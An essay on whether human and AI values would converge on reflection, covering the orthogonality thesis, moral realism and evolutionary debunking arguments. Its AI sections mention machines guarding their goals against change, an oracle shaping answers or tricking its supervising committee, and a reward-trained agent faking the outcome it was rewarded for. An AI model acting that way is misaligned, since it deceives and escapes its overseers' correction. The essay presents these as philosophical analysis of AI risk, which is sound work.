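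The survey is only modest evidence against convergence. Philosophers build their reputations partly by disagreeing, and the survey would probably have left out any question on which they all agreed. One career is also a short time to work out what is good. On the other hand, 80% of the respondents belonged to the same philosophical tradition and more than half worked in the United States. If people with such similar training remain divided, people from different civilisations may find it harder to agree.

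### Why today's agreement may not last

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make a detailed case against expecting convergence. The essay was published by Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI may affect the long-term future. They assume that the best futures are a narrow target, so a society that gets even one important question wrong may lose most of the value it could have had. They conclude that people, even in good conditions, are unlikely to agree closely enough to aim at that target and to want to aim at it.

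They accept that people with very different outlooks now value health, wealth and autonomy, but point out that these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasant experience is good for a person, and someone who thinks what matters is people getting what they want can both campaign for the same hospital, because both want people to be healthy. If technology let them redesign human life, the hedonist might create beings in a state of uniform bliss who hardly want anything, and the other would see little point in such lives. Their agreement was about instrumental values, so it would end once everyone had health, wealth and autonomy.

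The same thing can happen to two people who each list improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists might begin with curing disease and then ending extreme poverty. Further down, an item on one list may rule out an item on the other, and the two people can work together for a century before they discover this.

Some present agreement also comes from pressure. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation after a long federal campaign against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Many countries abolished slavery because Britain pressed them to. Outward conformity can become sincere belief within a few generations, but people who agree because of pressure may stop agreeing once it ends.

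Finally, people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may not have had time to move far apart. Two people who leave the same spot and each walk 10 metres cannot be more than 20 metres apart, whichever way they go, so their closeness is no evidence that they will still be close after 100 miles. If their headings differ by one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Forethought describes moral reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which people change direction as they go. Random walkers also move apart, but more slowly, since on average they need a hundred times as many steps to get ten times as far apart.

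The comparison with walkers assumes that nothing draws people toward the same views. If something did, thinking for longer would bring them closer to agreement. There are some signs that this happens. People often change their moral views for reasons their earlier selves would have accepted, and many of us give extra weight to someone who has thought about a question for longer than we have. But members of one culture might do both because they began with the same assumptions. The philosophers' answers in 2009 and 2020 give little sign of convergence, although eleven years may be too short a time to show it.

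### Three reasons to expect more agreement

Much of the world has abandoned slavery, extended rights to women and come to admire democracy, so that most dictatorships now claim to be democratic. In the World Values Survey, people generally move from traditional to secular values and care more about self-expression as their societies grow richer. If education and argument caused these changes, more of both might make people's values more alike.

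Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people naturally regard a trend towards their own values as progress. The trend may also have had other causes. They suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first. Liberal values may have spread because they suit an industrial economy, and if so, they could decline in an economy that no longer needs human labour. The world has also become worse by some standards. There were no factory farms in 1900, and people now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year.

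These replies do not show that argument had no effect. British pressure explains why other countries ended slavery but not why so many people in Britain came to oppose it. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a stronger point about the problems that remain. Oppressed people won many past reforms by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do this, and a digital mind designed to enjoy servitude would not want to.

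The second reason for optimism is that many moral disputes are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because one expects doctors to put pressure on the elderly and the other does not. Others make reasoning mistakes they would admit if someone pointed them out. Better evidence could resolve such disputes, as the doctor might for the sisters. Nobody knows what share of moral disagreement is like this, and some clearly is not. Scott Alexander and his former girlfriend disagreed about creating additional happy people, apparently not because either was missing a fact. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people who start from different intuitions could reflect without making any mistakes and still disagree widely.

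AI may also help people reason better. Bostrom compares our greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because the human brain may be badly suited to philosophy. The Forethought essay accepts that AI will probably become better at moral reasoning than any human. Each person might run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

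People would still have to ask for this advice and follow it. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry out a programme rather than whether it is mistaken. Someone with an AI adviser could likewise tell it to take a religion or a nation's interests for granted. Others might listen to the advice and reject it. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that, after many years of reflection, they would no longer think their partner's interests more important than a stranger's. They would probably buy the present anyway. An entirely selfish person would use the AI to get more for themselves, just as Ann and Ben, in the water, would both still want the seat even if each had a perfect adviser.

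### Questions that reflection leaves open

Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, although people might not act on the moral truth even if they found it. If moral realism is false, they see a further obstacle, which is that any detailed view of what is good has many settings, or "free parameters", and two people need not choose the same ones.

They illustrate this with two people who already agree on classical utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness as possible. The two still have to decide what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which of the countless possible experiences are best, including many that no human has had. Human preferences evolved for ordinary life and give little guidance about such experiences. People who are not utilitarians must also decide which other things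 are good and how much of one to give up for another.

A small chance of disagreement on each question adds up. Suppose that twenty questions remain and that two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each one, independently of the others. The chance that they agree on all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

People can also reflect in different ways. When a strong intuition conflicts with a simple theory, one person may give up the intuition while another gives up the theory. People also differ in how far they will let reflection move them from their present views. Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate people's values in the way they would want does not remove this difficulty, because they may want different methods.

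Many people hold that humans would agree on reflection, while aliens and AIs would not agree with us. Forethought finds this less plausible than either the view that all of these minds would agree or the view that even humans would not. If people have to converge on a narrow target, shared human nature is too vague to lead them all there. Something else would have to, such as the strength of the arguments, and that might lead other minds there too.

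This conclusion relies heavily on the target being narrow. If futures that differ in a few settings are nearly equally good, two people who agree on nineteen of twenty questions could both be content, and similar brains might bring most of humanity close enough. It also matters what people need to agree on. Almost everyone can reject a future of torture without agreeing on which kind of happiness is best, which is why Yudkowsky's AI can block an outcome on weaker agreement than it needs to pursue one.

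### Small differences pursued to the limit

Carlsmith asks in *An even deeper atheism* what would happen if a person's values, rather than a machine's, controlled the whole future. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. For example, a superintelligent AI with almost the right values but without our dislike of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. The general idea is that two sets of values can recommend the same things in familiar circumstances but very different things when an agent with immense power searches for the best possible outcome. Carlsmith points out that this argument could apply to people too.

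Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a track across the city, so a passenger can take any of them, but they later separate and end in towns far apart. Most moral theories similarly tell people to give to charity and not to steal from the poor. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, can support the same charities as classical utilitarians for their whole lives. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

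People already disagree about some of the examples Yudkowsky uses. He thinks a future in which everyone lived in an "experience machine", enjoying a perfect illusion, would have lost nearly all its value. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with such a future. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 13% of philosophers said they would enter an experience machine and 77% said they would not. If both groups kept their answers after reflection, each might regard the other's ideal future as a terrible waste.

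Self-regarding values, such as Ann's and Ben's, make the problem worse. People might turn to more generous aims once they had all they wanted for themselves, but billionaires' current giving offers limited support for this. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

Humans have similar bodies, genes, brains and upbringings, which might keep their values close together however far people pursued them. Carlsmith agrees that these similarities matter but says nobody has shown that they are enough to make humans converge on reflection, a hypothesis he calls strong and convenient. He doesn't think every small difference is disastrous, though. He expects that a great many people, given total control of the future, would do far better with it than a machine that wanted only paperclips.

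He also doubts that agreement is what has kept people safe from one another. Nobody knows what their neighbours would do with absolute power, and we rely on laws, incentives and checks and balances to stop anyone from having it. People who want different things can also often trade, so each gets much of what they want without persuading the other.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay added that if every newcomer with different values made existing people worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. Yet a selfish person has no obvious reason to prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion, even though they would have ten times the share of power in the smaller one. The reader granted that this argument might not apply to newcomers who were warlike or who united against the existing population.

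## Could a mind be highly intelligent and want something entirely different?

People with very similar brains may still want different things, even after long reflection. A mind that did not start with a human brain could differ from us far more. Bostrom illustrated his orthogonality thesis with a graph that has intelligence and final goals on perpendicular, or "orthogonal", axes. An agent could in principle exist at more or less any point on the graph. One such agent would be a brilliant AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another would be an equally brilliant AI that only wants to calculate more digits of pi.

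Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis, also excludes goals that are too complicated to use. An agent that needed twenty years to look up its goals each time it checked them could hardly act intelligently.

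### Possible, no harder to build, or likely

People use the orthogonality thesis to make three claims of different strength. The possibility claim is that a highly intelligent mind could have almost any final goal. The equal-difficulty claim is that a mind with a strange goal would be no harder to build than one with any other goal. The likelihood claim is that the intelligent machines people actually build will probably want something alien to us.

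Bostrom defended the possibility claim, but added in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. Arbital calls the possibility claim the weak form of the thesis and also defends a strong form, which is close to the equal-difficulty claim. On the strong form, pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. A mind that wanted the number of apples on a table to be both odd and even would fail, because that is impossible for anyone. But if aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to plan at least as well.

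Neither claim makes strange goals likely. If a programmer reverses the score a chess program gives to each position and leaves the rest of the code alone, the program will try to lose. Such a program is possible and about as easy to write as an ordinary one. Yet nearly all chess programs try to win, because programmers want them to.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people move from the possibility claim to the likelihood claim without noticing. In a small poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The name may contribute to the confusion, since many people who know statistics take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

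Some people reach the likelihood claim by counting. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, points out that very few possible goals are compatible with human life, and asks why we should expect to hit such a small target without a specific reason. But developers will be aiming at the target, which is a specific reason to expect a hit, although they may miss. Arbital uses counting only to make readers less sure of their intuitions. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, so a claim that at least one of them has some odd property has that many chances to be true. Arbital concedes that the same reasoning would support the existence of minds that think 2 + 2 = 5.

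The human evidence is mixed. Armstrong notes that brilliant scientists have had very different values, from Einstein's humanitarianism to the cruelty of Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme in the Second World War. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazism. Ishii's case shows that great ability can go with terrible aims. Aaronson's observation suggests that this combination may be uncommon among humans, but that could be because these scientists all had human brains and, in many cases, a similar education.

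### A planner with a replaceable goal

The main argument for the possibility claim describes a machine that predicts the result of each available action, scores each result, and takes the action whose result scores highest.

Suppose that such a planner runs a metalworks in a town where a flood has destroyed many houses. It has a stock of steel wire and a week in which to use it, and it makes these predictions:

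| Action | Paperclips made | People sheltered |
|---|---|---|
| Start the clip machines at once | 2 million | 0 |
| Repair the generator, then run the clip machines | 5 million | 40 |
| Make tent frames | 0 | 600 |

The planner makes tent frames if the scoring rule gives a point for every person sheltered, and repairs the generator if the rule gives a point for every paperclip. Its predictions are the same in both cases. Under the paperclip rule, it still recognises that a delay will be worthwhile and predicts that tent frames would shelter 600 people, but that outcome earns no points.

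When results are uncertain, the planner can use expected utility, as Ann did in the water. The score of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

where Σ means a sum over all outcomes, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, and *U* is the scoring rule. All the planner's knowledge of the world is in P. A programmer can replace *U* with a different function without changing P. Armstrong says that the thesis is trivially true of any AI with this structure.

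Arbital connects this with Hume's distinction between facts and values. How many paperclips an action will produce and which action will produce the most are both questions of fact, which the planner can answer without judging what is good. So when it leaves people without shelter, it need not have made a mistake about the value of human life, and its behaviour is not evidence that all values are equally justified.

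If electromagnetism helps to make paperclips, a mind that cares only about paperclips will predict this and study it, provided it is a good planner. It therefore need not fall behind minds with real curiosity. Curiosity can be an instrumental value, as survival was for the swimmer with the medicine.

A very intelligent planner might also be able to rewrite its own scoring rule, but it would use its present rule to decide whether to do so. If it switched permanently from paperclips to shelter, it would make fewer paperclips, so the switch gets a low score. Arbital compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse because he does not want anyone killed.

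In exceptional cases, an agent may have reason to change its final goals. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others check that it had this goal, to get deals it would otherwise miss. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip machine and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the machine refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the machine obeys, its captor will build and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The machine calculates that obeying would lead to more paperclips, so it changes its goal as ordered.

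A real planner could not list every action and outcome. By early 2017, according to Arbital, researchers had described agents that could reason about rewriting themselves and keep whatever goal they started with. But the computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements the agents considered. If a statement of size *n* took 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, size 5 would take about 4 billion steps and size 6 about 18 billion billion. Practical machines therefore need drastic shortcuts. Anyone who thinks that every efficient AI must come to value all conscious life would have to explain why the shortcuts work for that goal but fail for paperclips.

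### What a denier has to believe

Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must accept several implausible claims. Suppose there is some goal, G, that no highly intelligent real-world agent could have. Then a human society determined to build such an agent with goal G would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. It would fail even if a powerful being threatened to destroy everyone unless they produced a design for the agent, which nobody would ever run. No training or evolutionary pressure could produce the agent either. Armstrong also counts a society as an agent, so a large, rich society determined to achieve G could not pursue it effectively. He thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature.

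His most interesting argument concerns an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect an oracle to a machine of ordinary human ability whose goal is G. The machine would query the oracle about the result of each option and choose the best one for G. In the metalworks, the oracle would fill in the table and the ordinary machine would read down one column. Together they would amount to a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must also think an oracle is impossible. But any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of actions, and it would be odd if that ability stopped working whenever the goal was G.

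This is a good argument against a strong form of the convergence claim, that every superintelligence humans could design would end up with one of a few goals. Designers who wanted G would know about the danger and try to prevent it. Armstrong adds that if designers do lose control of their systems' goals, those goals could just as well diverge as converge.

Armstrong admits that his argument has less force against the more modest view that highly intelligent minds cannot have some large categories of goals. Most of the surprising consequences he lists follow from the first, as he says, so a long list of them is no more evidence than a short one. An opponent also needs only one counterexample, a feasible goal that great intelligence rules out.

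The oracle argument also assumes that anyone can use accurate prediction to pursue any goal. An oracle has to decide which of countless lines of thought to follow, and we do not know whether a machine could do this very well without wanting things of its own. If it did want things, it might shape its answers to get them. Armstrong has a similar plan in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence and makes it serve G. He accepts that this fails if the superintelligence is clever enough to trick any committee.

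*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects more broadly that Armstrong's argument shows almost nothing about which agents people are likely to build. People may be able to build an agent with goal G and never do it, just as they have never filled the world with chess programs designed to lose, though they could.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how the thesis is used to argue that AI might destroy humanity. The usual argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine beyond human control would need general intelligence, meaning the human kind and more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental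 intelligence, which is only skill at reaching given goals. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

Müller and Cannon point out that some programs already play Go better than any person and threaten nobody, since these programs consider nothing outside the board. A Go machine would become dangerous if it could realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a machine that can have these thoughts could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out which battles matter and may lose one to win the war. They argue that since humans can question and change their goals, a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to as well.

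But even the general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war. She changed an instrumental goal to serve her final goal.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could think about its final goal, but doubts that it would often change it. The machine would need a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is the goal it already has. Suppose a machine whose goal is to win at Go considers the statement that killing all humans is bad. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the statement is false when killing them would not change the number of wins, and a very intelligent machine will notice that. If "bad" means "against the Ten Commandments", the machine may agree with the statement and not care. This would be different if there were moral truths that moved anyone who understood them, but Häggström is sceptical that there are any.

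Dung also rejects the argument that, because intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other, intelligence and good goals must go together. He thinks it rests on a misunderstanding of what it means for intelligence and goals to be independent. An intelligent psychopath is a human example of intelligence without good goals.

Häggström's reply works best for a machine with a definite final goal. He says humans are flexible because we do not know clearly what our final goals are, if we have any, so we try out different ones and other people can easily influence us. A machine that learned its goals from experience might be just as unclear about them. It could then behave much as Müller and Cannon expect, though it might not end up with goals we would like. Häggström also admits that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal.

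Müller and Cannon think a machine with great instrumental intelligence could cause very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, so they do not conclude that AI is safe.

### Minds without a separate scoring rule

The planner in the metalworks has its goal stored in one place, where a programmer can change it. But Armstrong accepts that neural networks and humans have no clear, separate utility function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, whereas evolved creatures learn what they need to know in order to survive and flourish.

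A planner with limited computing power would not fill in both columns of the table of predictions. If it cared only about paperclips, it would have little reason to find out how many people fit in a tent. After a few years, a paperclip planner and a shelter planner would know quite different things, and if a programmer swapped their scoring rules, both would do badly at first. This is an objection to the idea that a planner's goal can change overnight without hurting its performance. But both planners could still learn what they were missing, so it does not show that either had to have the goal it started with.

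The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a deeper version of the problem in the comments on Arbital's entry. Taken literally, the thesis seems to require an agent to do a lot of thinking that has little to do with its goal and that any goal could direct. He suspected this may be impossible, and that at some level of detail an agent's behaviour has to reflect what it wants. An agent with a complicated goal would then have to do at least slightly more work than an agent with a simple one. Christiano thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high.

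However, he did not think a small loss of efficiency would matter much. Suppose that two projects compete, the more productive one wins, and each project's productivity varies by chance, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time. Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis should count as true if a paperclip maximiser could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. By that standard, goals and intelligence could be somewhat linked without much practical effect.

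The possibility claim also requires only that some design works for each goal. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a mathematical design for a general learning machine. It can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make it care about creating large diamonds in the world. Other designs may not have this limit. But the example also weakens one of Armstrong's arguments, in which he matches AIXI and its relatives to any measurable goal by rewarding them for progress. A machine trained this way may want the reward rather than the goal, and would then be willing to fake the diamonds to get it.

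Separability matters most for the equal-difficulty claim. If developers cannot find the goal inside a trained network, they cannot swap it as they would in the planner. They have to train the network further to give it a new goal, and some goals may be much easier to train than others.

### Goals that may not support great intelligence

Some preferences would handicap any agent that had them. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny each time to exchange a drink for one he likes better. After 300 exchanges he has the drink he began with and is £3 poorer. A reader of Arbital's entry used circular preferences like these to question the thesis. Its defenders can reply that such preferences do not count as a goal, but the reader expected us to discover more such restrictions as we learn more about intelligence. If "goal" means whatever a powerful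 agent is able to want, the thesis is true by definition and does not identify which goals those are.

Knowledge can also undermine a goal. The same reader mentioned an agent that wants to maximise phlogiston, the substance early chemists believed was released in burning. Once the agent learned that phlogiston does not exist, it would have to reinterpret its goal or be left with nothing to pursue. A paperclip machine might have a milder version of this problem when deciding what counts as a paperclip.

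The simplicity of a goal seems less of an obstacle, because even a simple goal could require great intelligence to achieve. An agent that only wanted to keep one lamp lit would not need much intelligence on an ordinary day. But if it wanted the lamp to stay lit for a billion years, it would have to plan for wars, earthquakes and changes in the sun.

Christiano had a different worry about stability. Some of a powerful agent's internal processes may become good at spreading themselves rather than at serving the agent's goal. If suppressing them takes constant effort, an agent that simply wanted to expand its influence might spend less effort on this and have an advantage. He thought most plausible failures of the thesis would be bad news, because a powerful machine seemed less likely to be able to keep human values than a goal like making paperclips.

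### What the thesis leaves open

Despite these objections, the possibility claim holds for a wide range of goals, although nobody can yet say exactly which goals it excludes. To judge what a particular machine is likely to want, we need to know how it came to exist. Bostrom suggests looking at what its designers intended and how competent they were.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* gives several reasons why intelligent machines might tend to have goals we could accept. Most developers want such machines, which may be about as easy to build as any others. Understanding social behaviour may also be impossible, or much harder, without some real sense of social responsibility. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human-like values. This is a claim about what people are likely to build, and the orthogonality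 thesis does not support it.

Häggström describes a range of possibilities, which Armstrong suggested to him, for how a machine's final goal might change as the machine becomes more intelligent. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the machine can settle on almost any goal. If every sufficiently intelligent mind discovers and obeys the same moral truth, it can settle on only one. There might also be a limited number of goals it could settle on, depending on the goal it started with. Designers could not then give it any final goal they liked, but they could try to start it with a goal close to a good one.

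*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis in a suitably modest way. Training a machine to be very good at reasoning from ends to means guarantees neither that it will care about human welfare or the moral good nor that it will be indifferent to them. Which is more likely depends on what training or evolution tends to produce.

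## Would reason lead an intelligent mind to moral truth?

Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon would fail if there were moral truths that moved anyone who understood them. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might then discover that people matter and change its goal, whatever its programmers had intended. The argument that this would happen has four premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
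2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would find them.
3. Finding them would move the mind to act on them.
4. The moral truths resemble human values.

If all four hold, a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to share human values. Dung credits a version of the first three to Häggström, who raised them as a difficulty for the orthogonality thesis.

The conclusion needs every premise. Suppose a superintelligent machine takes over the metalworks in the flooded town. If there are no moral truths, it has none to discover. If there are some but even a superintelligence cannot discover them, it keeps making paperclips. It might discover them and not care, in which case it could explain the duty to shelter flood victims and still make paperclips. Or it might discover and obey them, but they might require something the townspeople would hate. The convergence claim could then be true, but these minds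 would converge on values that are not ours.

If each of the four premises is 70% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

### Moral truths and mathematical truths

Moral realists often compare ethics with mathematics. Nobody can see or touch the number 7, yet it is prime, and it would still be prime if everyone denied it. Parfit thought some claims about what matters are true in a similar way, and that we discover them by thinking. If so, a mind that could prove theorems no human mathematician could might also discover moral truths we have missed.

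The philosopher Peter Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which can carry people further than they meant to go. Learning to count sheep, for example, is a step toward discovering prime numbers. Similarly, people who have to justify their conduct to their own group must appeal to more than their own interests. Singer thinks that once they do this, they will struggle to find a good reason to consider only the group's interests.

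Realists can also use Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. They say a fully rational person would see that the day makes no difference, and a far more intelligent mind should likewise see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. That mind would need mathematics and logic to take over the world, and it would be odd if its reasoning failed only on morality. Aaronson adds that a machine pursuing paperclips would have mastered human moral philosophy, if only to deceive people, but never used it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is obvious.

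A follower of Hume can answer that the man has no false belief for intelligence to correct. He knows that the names of days are conventions and that he will be the one who suffers. If we still call him irrational, we need a separate argument that every superb planner must be rational in that sense.

The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness, because a moral mistake need not get in the way of a planner's goal. A planner that thinks 7 × 8 is 54 will order the wrong amount of wire whether it is making paperclips or tent frames, so it has a reason to correct the mistake whatever its goal is. If it wrongly believes that paperclips matter more than people, it makes just as many paperclips as before. It may need to predict what people will call wrong, but that requires knowing about people, not knowing whether their moral views are true.

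Some realists accept that intelligence may not be enough to reach moral truth. Many sets of moral beliefs could be free of contradictions, and the true set need not stand out from the others. Reasoning might then make each mind's beliefs more consistent without bringing them closer to the truth.

### Could evolution have led us to moral truth?

Human beings are the only minds we know of that might have discovered moral truths. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argues that if such truths are independent of all our attitudes, we have no good explanation of how we could have found them.

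Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that took kinship as a reason to attack someone would have left few descendants. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel they ought to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not object. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might care about our own survival only because it was useful to the community. Street accepts that culture and reflection also shape our moral judgements, but thinks those judgements would have been very different if we had evolved different tendencies.

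A realist has to say whether this evolutionary influence had anything to do with moral truth. If it did not, natural selection pushed our values about as wind and tide push a boat whose crew wants to reach Bermuda, and our values could match the moral truth only by luck. A realist may reply that people can reflect on their values and correct them, as a crew can steer. Street answers that we can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, together with the facts. If evolution has distorted most of our moral judgements, the ones we rely on to correct the others are probably distorted too.

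The other option is to say that our ancestors survived partly because they could grasp moral truths. Parfit suggested that evolution may have favoured our ability to respond to reasons as it favoured speed in cheetahs. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that parents who judged that they should care for their children generally did so, and left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. Her explanation also covers judgements that many people now reject. People everywhere tend to favour their own group over outsiders, and a realist who thinks this is a mistake cannot say that the tendency arose because our ancestors saw it was right.

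Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have replied that at least one moral principle does not look like a product of natural selection. This is the principle that everyone's good counts equally, including that of strangers who can never return a favour. They think people reach it by reason, a general ability that evolved for other purposes. The same ability lets people do astrophysics, although our distant ancestors never needed to.

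Street rejects the comparison with astrophysics because she thinks that an ability to grasp independent moral truths would have to be highly specialised, and that it could no more arise by accident than an eye could. This seems hasty, because a realist can reply that the ability is just general reasoning applied to a new subject. But that reply works only if general reasoning can discover what is worth wanting, which Hume denied.

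Another realist reply is that evolution made injuries hurt, and if pain is bad in itself, we are right to think so without any special moral sense. Street points to patients who report, after certain drugs or operations, that they feel the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. So the sensation alone does not seem to be bad. A realist can accept this, because the badness of pain may depend on whether a creature minds it without depending on what anyone believes about value. For example, even if your pain is bad only if you mind it, I may be wrong to think that it does not matter.

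Minds that did not evolve would escape evolution's distortions, but they would face the same difficulty. A machine gets its first values from its programmers or its training and, as Häggström argued, would judge any other values by those first ones. Escaping evolution's distortions would therefore not be enough to bring it near the moral truth.

### Knowing that stealing is wrong

Vera, a cashier, takes £20 from the till every Friday. She agrees that stealing is wrong and could explain why to schoolchildren. Taking the money does not bother her, and she worries only that her manager might notice.

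Motivational internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have some motive not to do it. On their view, Vera does not really judge that stealing is wrong. She may only be reporting what other people call wrong. Externalists think that Vera understands that stealing is wrong but has no desire to do what is right.

If externalism is true, a superintelligent machine could, like Vera, know moral truths without being moved to act on them. Dung argues that internalism does not rule this out, although it seems to. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and describing Vera's state of mind differently does not make her more honest. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not made a sincere moral judgement, but it would still have killed everyone.

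An internalist might reply that the machine has missed something, and that a superintelligence should not miss anything. But if nobody can make a real moral judgement without having the right motive, a mind may need more than intelligence to make one. The problem is then with the second premise rather than the third, because we can no longer assume that a very intelligent mind would find moral truths in the sense the internalist requires.

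Many internalists hold weaker views. Some think that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or rational in practical matters, and a machine might be neither. Others accept that a stronger motive can outweigh the moral one, so Vera might feel a twinge of guilt and take the money anyway.

Specialists are divided. According to Dung, 65% of the metaethicists in Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably smaller.

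### An argument that moves every mind

Yudkowsky takes the Humean side further in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. He points out that a mind is a physical system, and that for any system that accepts an argument, we could in principle build a similar one that rejects it. If one transistor in a machine outputs +3 volts when the machine has been persuaded, an engineer could add a part that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment, however good the argument is.

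He suspects that people who expect every AI to see reason are imagining a ghost inside the machine that reads the program and can refuse to follow it. But the program is the mind, and removing it would leave something like a rock, not a perfectly open-minded philosopher.

This applies to ordinary facts as well as to morality. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A standard rule gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red. Another mind, with different assumptions about barrels, could follow the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7. Yudkowsky still considers facts about barrels objective, and he concludes that a claim's objectivity cannot depend on its power to persuade every possible mind.

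Believers in moral convergence can reasonably object that they meant only minds that reason well, not sabotaged machines. A mind with absurd assumptions about barrels will lose its bets, and one that misjudges everything in this way will not achieve much, so we have a reason to leave it out. Realists need a similar reason to leave out a mind that ignores morality but achieves whatever it wants. The most ambitious attempt to provide one is the argument that anything that acts for reasons is already committed to morality.

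### Morality from agency itself

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard developed this idea from Kant. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons. They get many of their reasons from how they see themselves, for example as a parent or a doctor. A woman who stops being a doctor still needs some conception of herself to have any reasons at all. Korsgaard uses "humanity" to mean this basic identity as a being who needs reasons to act. She concludes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all" (reprinted in Philosophy News).

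That does not yet require anyone to care about other people. An egoist can consistently follow the principle of always serving his own interests, and Ann and Ben could each value their own humanity while they fight over the seat. Korsgaard therefore adds that reasons are not private, so if my humanity gives me a reason, yours must give me one too. Her case for morality depends mostly on this step, which is easy to doubt because Ben can understand exactly why Ann wants the seat without wanting to let her have it.

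Korsgaard's later argument for valuing one's own humanity, in *Valuing Our Humanity*, drops the general claim that whatever makes all other value possible must itself be valuable. She says that to value people is to treat the things they choose as worth having, and that we already treat our own choices that way. A paperclip machine might value itself in this sense just by treating paperclips as worth having, but that would not help anyone else.

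In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) objects to the whole strategy. Even if nothing can count as an agent without the aims from which Korsgaard derives morality, a being could say that it does not care about being an agent. It could be happy as a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks those aims. Similarly, the rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play chess, and someone who uses the pieces to play a slightly different game has done nothing wrong.

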